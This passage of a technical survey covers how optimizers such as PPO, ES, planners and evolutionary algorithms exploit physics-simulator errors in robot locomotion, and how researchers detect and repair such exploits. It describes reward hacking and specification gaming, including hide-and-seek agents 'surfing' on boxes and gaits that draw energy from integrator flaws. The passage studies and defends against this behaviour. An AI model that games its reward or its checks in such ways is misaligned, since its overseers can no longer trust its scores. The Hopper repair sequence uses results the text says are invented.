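Smoothing can lead an optimizer toward contacts that don't exist yet. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) describes a pusher and an object for which smoothing makes the derivative positive at every command, even one that leaves the pusher short of the object. The paper also bounds how far the smoothed motion can depart from the unsmoothed one, but the proof assumes that a force at one contact doesn't accelerate the body at another. Two feet attached to the same torso would normally violate that assumption.

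Whether an optimizer can exploit smoothing depends on whether the smoothing affects the simulated motion or only the derivatives. Paulus and colleagues show that contact forces at a distance make a four-legged robot hover as if it stood on foam, so they use these forces only to calculate derivatives and leave the simulated motion unchanged. The false forces can then send the search in a bad direction, but they can't raise a motion's score. If they also affect the motion, a hovering gait can score higher because of them.

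Training with smoothed contacts doesn't always produce exploits. *DiffSim2Real* (2024) reports that policies trained entirely with smoothed contacts ran on a real four-legged robot. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, use much stiffer contacts and stabilise the derivatives by averaging several slightly different copies of the simulation after each hard contact. Their policies worked on a real humanoid. Averaging over small differences in position and speed should also weaken any exploit that needs an exact landing, though they didn't test this.

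Noise can help a trajectory optimizer too. In *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022), a standard optimizer failed on a contact task because its derivatives gave no useful information, and a version with random perturbations succeeded. The researchers recommend reducing the noise as the search proceeds. By the earlier calculation, this schedule suits narrow exploits, because the optimizer can find one while the noise is wide and stay on it as the noise shrinks.

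### Horizon, restarts, reward and budget

Many exploits lower the reward before they raise it. Suppose that, compared with ordinary running, a robot earns 1 point less per command while it winds up for 20 commands, then 3 points more per command for the next 50. A planner that looks 15 commands ahead would count only the loss. It would have to look at least 27 commands ahead for the exploit to score higher than running. ES uses the total for the whole episode, which is 130 points higher with the exploit.

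PPO and SAC usually discount later rewards. If each command's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, the exploit is worth about 79 points at the start of the wind-up. At 90%, it is worth −5, so the same algorithm would learn to avoid it.

Restarts give an optimizer several independent chances to find an exploit. If one run has a 10% chance, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five runs will find one. But with a fixed total budget, each of the five runs gets only a fifth of the steps, which may be too few to learn to walk at all. Returning to good earlier agents, as one variant of PETS tuning did, can make finding an exploit less likely if it removes an agent during the low-reward wind-up.

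The reward can also make a flaw unprofitable, as a large upright bonus does with leaps that end in a fall.

Optimizers can reach similar scores with very different budgets. To reach a return of about 6,000 on the Humanoid, Lehman and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm 62.5 million episodes and ES one million. TRPO used 21.5 million simulation steps, or about 21,500 full-length episodes. If each episode had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering some flaw, the genetic algorithm would almost certainly have triggered it, while ES would have had a 63% chance and TRPO only 2%. The true chance per episode would differ between the methods, but anyone who ignores the budget when comparing them could easily mistake fewer attempts for resistance to exploits.

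### Flaws and optimizers compared

Locomotion benchmarks contain no well-documented exploit by PPO or SAC, but there is one from another MuJoCo environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to "surf" on boxes to get into the hiders' forts, and the agents repeatedly found new physics bugs. Surfing may not meet the definition used here, because if the environment let agents push themselves along while standing on a box, surfing resulted from the agents' design and not from an error in the engine.

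In the table, "predicted" marks an inference from the factors above, and "unknown" means neither the evidence nor these factors give a clear answer.

| Flaw | Evolved creatures | ES | PPO, SAC and similar methods | Sampling planners | Gradient-based and contact-implicit methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrator adds energy to fast limbs | documented: twitching swimmers | unknown | predicted if rough timing is enough | predicted | unknown |
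| Engine detects landings late | documented: vibrating soft robots | predicted if most landings gain energy | predicted if most landings gain energy | predicted, even with exact timing, when planning in the engine | predicted for small timing errors |
| Collision handling is wrong | documented: corner-striking jumpers | predicted to miss it if the pose must be exact | documented in hide-and-seek, mechanism uncertain | predicted if the payoff is within the horizon | predicted to miss it if the pose must be exact |
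| Joint stops add energy | unknown | documented jump, energy not measured | predicted without a joint penalty | predicted | predicted |
| Friction gives too much grip | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | predicted with smoothed friction |
| Speeds run away or overflow | documented, but not as a repeatable gait | unknown | unknown | documented overflow, effect on score uncertain | unknown |
| Contact acts at a distance | predicted if the engine smooths contact | predicted if the engine smooths contact | predicted if the engine smooths contact | predicted if the engine smooths contact | documented: box pushed without contact |

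No row contains well-measured exploits of the same flaw by two kinds of optimizer. The documented cases also come from different bodies and physics engines, so even two in the same row wouldn't show that both optimizers find the same flaw in the same environment.

### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have trained several kinds of optimizer on the same body with a known error in the physics. The closest studies concern reward flaws. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from five algorithms, including PPO and SAC, and 15 environments, some of which used MuJoCo. But two of the algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, choose from a fixed list of actions, so they can't control MuJoCo's continuous motors without modification. The five algorithms are therefore unlikely to have all faced the same bodies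 under the same conditions.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three algorithms on the same exploitable reward, though it trains models that process text and images rather than robots. The algorithms' ranking by resistance to the flaw changed with model size. If something similar happens in locomotion, a result on Hopper may not hold for the Humanoid.

*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a game environment to look for exploits such as walls that players can walk through. It compares learning agents with a scripted agent. This comparison can show how much learning helps, but not how two learning methods differ.

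### A test with a planted flaw

A better test would plant one error in an otherwise accurate simulation. Hopper would be a suitable body because every kind of optimizer can handle its three motors. The engine could run with a very short time step, so that its own errors stay small, and treat the knee stop as an undamped spring. The planted flaw would make the stop return

(1 + g) × the energy it received

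but only if the knee hits the stop at a speed within w of 15 radians per second. The number g sets the size of the flaw, and w sets how precisely the robot must move to use it. With g = 0.5, a stop that receives 20 J returns 30 J. With g = 0, there is no flaw, which provides the control.

Each optimizer should have a reward that lets it hop well when g = 0. Pagliuca and colleagues argue that comparing different classes of algorithm fairly requires tuning the reward for each class. The experimenter should fix these rewards before adding the flaw, and none should penalise joints at their limits, because that would directly discourage the planted exploit. Different rewards can also change how much reward the flaw yields, so a second set of runs should try each optimizer with the others' rewards.

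The budget should count every simulated command, including those a planner uses only to make predictions. A planner that tests 100 sequences of 30 commands before each move uses 3,000 simulated commands per move. With a budget of 50 million, it could complete about 17 episodes of 1,000 commands, while PPO could complete 50,000. Reporting computing time would also be useful, because calculating derivatives takes longer than running the simulation forwards.

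To test a contact-implicit optimizer, the experimenter would have to include the faulty knee stop in the solver's own equations, then replay the finished motion in the engine and count only energy gains that also appear there. The experimenter could evolve bodies in a separate experiment, because changing the leg's weight or length changes how easily the knee reaches the required speed.

The simulator can record exactly how much energy the flaw supplies, so no one has to judge whether a gait looks strange. A run could count as an exploit if the flaw supplies more than 10% of the energy that enters the body and the robot slows down as the experimenter gradually reduces g to zero. The speed condition excludes robots that trigger the flaw by accident and gain nothing from it.

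If the noise calculation is right, reducing w from 10 to 1 radian per second should lower the share of PPO runs with an exploit much more than the share of planner runs with one, when the planner copies the engine's exact state. If both shares fall equally, noise is probably not the main reason the two optimizers differ.

### How many runs would be enough?

If an optimizer finds an exploit in 10% of runs, ten independent runs will all miss it with a probability of

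0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

If an optimizer finds an exploit in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once. Using only ten runs per optimizer can also create a false difference between them. If two optimizers both find the exploit in 10% of runs, there is a 45% chance that one will find it at least once in its ten runs and the other won't find it at all.

An experiment needs about 62 runs per optimizer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. For 10% against 50%, about 20 are enough. Agents that copy one another during training, as in population-based tuning, don't count as separate runs.

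Testing five optimizers on three sizes of flaw at two levels of precision, with 30 seeds for each combination, would require 900 runs, plus 150 controls without the flaw. At 50 million simulated commands per run, a system that simulates 100,000 commands per second would take about six days, not counting time to tune the rewards or train the networks.

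## Repairs, and whether they hold against another optimizer

Researchers who find an exploit can change the physics engine, the task or the search. Once the engine no longer adds energy at a joint limit, no optimizer can gain energy there. A penalty makes the error less rewarding and added noise makes it harder to use, but both leave it in the engine, so a different optimizer may still exploit it. No published locomotion study appears to have repaired an exploit and then tested the repair against another kind of optimizer. Much of what follows therefore rests on calculation.

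### Changing the engine

The costs in the table are rough estimates, based on how often the engine has to calculate accelerations.

| Change | Extra computing | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time step five times shorter | 5 times as many engine steps | smaller errors of the same kind, and collisions the engine ignores by design |
| Semi-implicit Euler instead of explicit Euler | almost none | errors at contacts and in fast spins |
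| Runge-Kutta instead of semi-implicit Euler | about 4 times the work per step | errors at contacts |
| More contact damping | almost none | late detection, and instability in light feet |
| Lower cap on separation speed | almost none | a small gain from each overlap |

Shortening HalfCheetah's time step from 0.01 to 0.002 s raises the number of engine steps in a run of 50 million commands from 250 million to 1.25 billion. At 100,000 steps per second, the simulation time rises from 42 minutes to about three and a half hours. The worst-case energy gain from a late-detected landing falls to 1/25, because it is proportional to the square of the step. With explicit Euler, a spring's energy gain per step also falls to 1/25, but there are five times as many steps, so the growth rate per second falls only to about a fifth.

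On a fixed body, these improvements hold for any optimizer, but evolution can undo them by changing the body. If a limb halves in every dimension and keeps the same joint spring, the square of its frequency rises 32-fold, which more than cancels the 25-fold improvement. An integrator that adjusts its step as the creature moves, like the one in Sims's published simulator, is safer for evolving bodies. In engines with Baumgarte stabilization, β has to shrink along with the time step, or the smaller step will make the corrective push stronger.

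The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method calculates the acceleration four times per step. On the spring example with wh = 0.2, it loses about one millionth of the energy per step, whereas explicit Euler gains 4%. That makes it a good repair for whirling limbs. For landings, four shorter steps with the same total computation are probably better, because an impact in the middle of a step breaks the smoothness that Runge-Kutta's accuracy depends on. *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009) adds that higher-order integrators are hard to combine with continuous collision detection, so engines often have to compromise on one to get the other.

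Boeing also explains how deep overlaps persist in an engine meant to remove them. A typical engine resolves the deepest contact first, which can change the depth of other contacts or create new ones that the engine doesn't detect until the next step. It may then overcompensate with a large push. Boeing describes evolved bipeds that drive a foot deep into the ground to get this push. Their bodies were fixed, so evolution exploited the engine through the controller alone, while Cheney's soft robots exploited much the same flaw by shrinking.

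Lowering the cap on separation speed from 3 to 0.5 m/s cuts the maximum energy a 1 kg foot can gain per overlap from 4.5 J to 0.125 J. The flaw remains, and an optimizer that produced 20 such overlaps a second would still gain 2.5 W. The foot would also take 0.04 s to leave a 2 cm overlap, and could push off from inside the floor during that time.

Damping can add energy to light bodies. Suppose the engine applies a damping force of c times the speed at the start of the step. With c = 100 N s/m and a step of 0.01 s, the force stops a 1 kg foot in exactly one step, but it sends a 0.4 kg foot back at 1.5 times its original speed, with 2.25 times the energy. MuJoCo reduces this risk by scaling its damping to the inertia behind the contact. In an engine with a fixed constant, a repair that works for PPO on a standard body could create a new flaw for an evolutionary algorithm that also varies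 the body to exploit.

Tuning the engine's settings to real data is a weaker repair. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) reports that this narrowed the gap between simulated motions and a real dataset. But a tuned friction or damping value can cancel an integration error in the recorded motions without cancelling it in others, and an optimizer is likely to produce motions that nobody recorded. Switching engines doesn't avoid the problem either, since Boeing tested thirteen and found none adequate in every respect.

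### Changing the task

A penalty works only if it subtracts more reward than the exploit adds, and both amounts depend on the optimizer. Suppose a joint-stop jump earns an ES Humanoid 40 points more than walking, and the robot holds ten joints past their limits for ten steps to do it. A penalty of 0.5 per joint per step subtracts 50 points, so walking scores higher. A planner might find a jump that overextends only two joints for ten steps. The penalty would then be 10 points, so the jump would beat walking even if it earned only 15 points more before the penalty. Pagliuca and colleagues' joint-limit penalty stopped the jumps under ES, but that doesn't show it would stop them under a planner.

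Penalties on effort can even make an exploit more attractive, because they don't count energy supplied by the physics engine. If a stride takes 20 J and the engine supplies 5 J of it, the robot is penalized for only 15 J. Increasing the penalty on motor work makes those 5 J more valuable. An effort penalty is more useful against an exploit that needs the motors to push hard, as the joint-stop jump does.

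Penalties on impact target deep overlaps more directly, but they also penalize legitimate running, which involves hard landings. If the penalty grows with the square of the contact force, four taps at a quarter of the force incur only a quarter of the penalty for one heavy landing. An optimizer that can control rapid tapping may therefore switch to it and keep most of the energy gained from the overlaps.

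Ending the episode on an implausible state takes almost no computing time and can save some, but the limit is hard to choose. A speed limit of 20 m/s would stop a runaway HalfCheetah but still allow it to gain energy from simulator errors at lower speeds. A limit on unexplained energy is better, because it doesn't depend on what the gait looks like. The environment could add up the energy that the floor, the joint stops and the integrator have supplied, and end the episode when the total exceeds, say, 5% of the motors' work so far plus a small allowance for the first steps. Like the energy audit it is based on, this rule would miss exploits that rely on grip alone.

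An early ending must also cost the robot something, or the optimizer may seek it out, as one of Singh's policies did.

### Adding noise

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise a simulation should contain. They evolved neural networks to make Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, either avoid obstacles or approach a lamp. For each task, they did five evolutionary runs with no noise, five with the noise level measured on the real robot, and five with double that level. They then ran the networks on the robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

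| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| as measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers assigned the scores themselves, and each average comes from only five networks. Some of the failures are more informative than the averages. In a simulation without noise, one robot learned to turn exactly 90 degrees every time and circle the room forever. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it hit obstacles because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

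A repair that targets one exploit can make another possible. With the simulation's noise doubled, one robot came to depend on the noise. When it faced the lamp directly, the readings from its two light sensors were each just too low to make it drive forward. In the simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side and hardly approached the lamp.

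Noise also affects optimizers differently. PPO already randomises its actions, so a little more noise in the motors would barely change its search. The same noise would affect ES much more, because its actions are almost exact. A planner that copies the engine's full state can compensate for any disturbance applied before it plans, so the disturbance has to come after the planner has chosen its command.

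The 1% change in time step used to test for exploits of landing times can also be an easy repair, if the step length varies from one episode to the next. After 50 steps, the contact checks have shifted by half a step relative to a fixed rhythm, so a memorised rhythm soon fails. The repair works only if the planner has no access to the new step length.

### Randomising the physics

Domain randomization trains a policy on many versions of the simulator that differ in mass, friction, delay and other properties. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) used it for small flying robots and ran the resulting policy on three different quadrotors. Policies trained this way also worked much better on Muratore and colleagues' balancing plate. Both studies measured transfer to hardware, not whether randomization removed a simulator exploit.

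Varying friction and mass across versions of the simulator can remove an exploit that depends on one particular value of either, but not one that depends on an error all the versions share, such as an error in the integrator.

Randomization can also make a gait more cautious than the real floor requires. Suppose a fast gait scores 100 when the friction coefficient is at least 0.6 and falls, scoring 0, when it is lower. A cautious gait scores 60 on any floor. With friction drawn evenly between 0.2 and 1.0, the fast gait averages 50, so training selects the cautious one. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, the robot scores 40 points less than it would have with the fast gait.

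*Too Much of a Good Thing*, citing work on two-legged robots, argues that excessive randomization makes policies conservative, and that legged-robot teams have therefore turned to measuring their robots more carefully. But an accurate simulator can also hinder learning. A larger humanoid needs stiffer joint control to hold itself up. If every dimension doubles, the required stiffness rises 16-fold, while the available motor torque rises only 8-fold. PPO explores by sending random target positions to the joints, and a target that used half of the small robot's torque uses all of the large robot's. Much of the exploration then drives the motors to their limits.

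The paper's remedy is to learn a movement in an easy simulator and transfer it to an accurate one. In its one case study, on the humanoid Apollo, a policy learned to walk in an IsaacLab model with no joint friction, delays, or limits on torque and speed. A second network learned to predict the robot's next posture and foot contacts. The researchers then trained a new policy in a MuJoCo model they had checked against the hardware, rewarding it for following those predictions. This policy ran on the real robot without further training. The paper reports no comparison with training directly in MuJoCo, so the benefit is unproven.

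An easy simulator may well have more exploits, but only postures and contacts pass to the second stage, so any energy IsaacLab wrongly supplied doesn't carry over. If a movement needs that energy, the second policy must either fall short of the movement or find an error in MuJoCo that supplies the energy instead. Both stages used reinforcement learning, so the case study doesn't show what a planner or an evolutionary algorithm would find there.

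### Training in several engines at once

Boeing evolved walking controllers for a small biped, Andy2, and ran them on the real robot. Of eight gaits evolved in a single engine, two worked to some degree, and one of these only sometimes produced half a step. The robot walked with all eight gaits evolved in several engines at once. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would arise by chance in less than 1% of such experiments. Using several engines relies on the idea that an exploit of one engine's contact errors is unlikely to work in all the others. *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (Boeing and Braunl, 2012) later presented this as a general method. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) used two simulators to evolve whole-body motion for another humanoid, Nao.

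The method takes fairly little computing time. Two engines took 1.8 times as long as one, and five took about 4.5 times as long. The whole approach needed less than a fifth of the computing time of a single high-fidelity simulator, whose gaits didn't always transfer either. However, one multi-engine gait performed worse than the best single-engine gait.

Whether an exploit wins can depend on how researchers combine the scores. Suppose an ordinary gait scores 10 in each of four engines, and an exploit scores 60 in one and 0 in the rest. The exploit wins by 60 to 40 if researchers add the scores, but loses if they use each gait's lowest score. Neither rule helps if the engines share a flaw. Late in one of Boeing's runs, the best controller improved in three engines and got worse in the fourth. Without the real robot, he couldn't tell whether the fourth engine was wrong or the other three shared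 an error. Engines that copy MuJoCo's contact model would be a poor set because they would share any flaws in it.

Other optimizers might get around the method. Boeing's controllers followed fixed curves, adjusted at most by the tilt of the torso. A large neural network with memory could identify the engine from how the floor responds to the first few steps, then use a different exploit in each. A planner chooses new commands in every engine, so for the method to work, it would have to find one command sequence that works in all of them.

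*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) introduces the transferability approach, which also compares simulations with something outside them. It gives each candidate a second score, predicted from a few tests on the real robot, for how closely its simulated behaviour should match its real behaviour. For a body that nobody has built, a very fine-grained simulation could stand in for the robot. But the predictions depend on which motions have been tested. A new optimizer may produce motions unlike any of those, and an exploit could then get a good score.

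### A worked order of repair

The Hopper from the earlier example, which gained 9 J per hop from its knee stop, can show how to order these repairs. The results are again invented. Suppose PPO found the gait.

1. The researchers fix the physics. They shorten the engine step from 0.008 to 0.002 s, which takes four times as much simulation, and the knee stop's gift falls to 0.3 J per hop. They keep both the suspicious policy and the ordinary control policy, and run them again after every later change. If the control stops hopping, the repair has damaged lawful motion.
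2. They rerun PPO from scratch with 30 seeds, enough to be fairly sure of seeing an exploit that occurs in 10% of runs. They leave out any penalty on joint limits, so that it can't hide a remaining flaw. They also continue training from the saved suspicious policy, which is already close to the old flaw. No run gains more than 0.5 J per hop from the stop.
3. They attack the repaired engine with a sampling planner that copies its exact state. They reward the planner for energy supplied by the floor, the joint stops and the integrator, and ignore speed. It therefore doesn't have to learn to hop well before it can find an error.

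The planner finds a motion in which Hopper taps its toe on the floor 25 times a second and gains 0.4 J per tap, or 10 W, compared with the roughly 50 W its motors supply in ordinary hopping. PPO's random actions had disrupted this rhythm. The researchers find that someone had shortened the contact's time constant to make the floor feel harder. They restore the default, and the planner's best gain drops to 0.2 W. They then rerun PPO because the floor has changed.

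The attack takes much less computation than the reruns. If the planner tests 100 sequences of 30 commands before each move, ten simulated seconds take 15 million engine steps, or two and a half minutes at 100,000 steps per second. Thirty PPO runs of 50 million commands each take 6 billion steps, or about 17 hours. The researchers therefore have time to run a hundred attacks from different postures, including mid-fall postures that PPO rarely reaches.

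The researchers consider a penalty for hitting joint limits only at this stage, perhaps because a real knee would wear out. If they later let the leg's shape evolve, they have to search for exploits again with an evolutionary algorithm.
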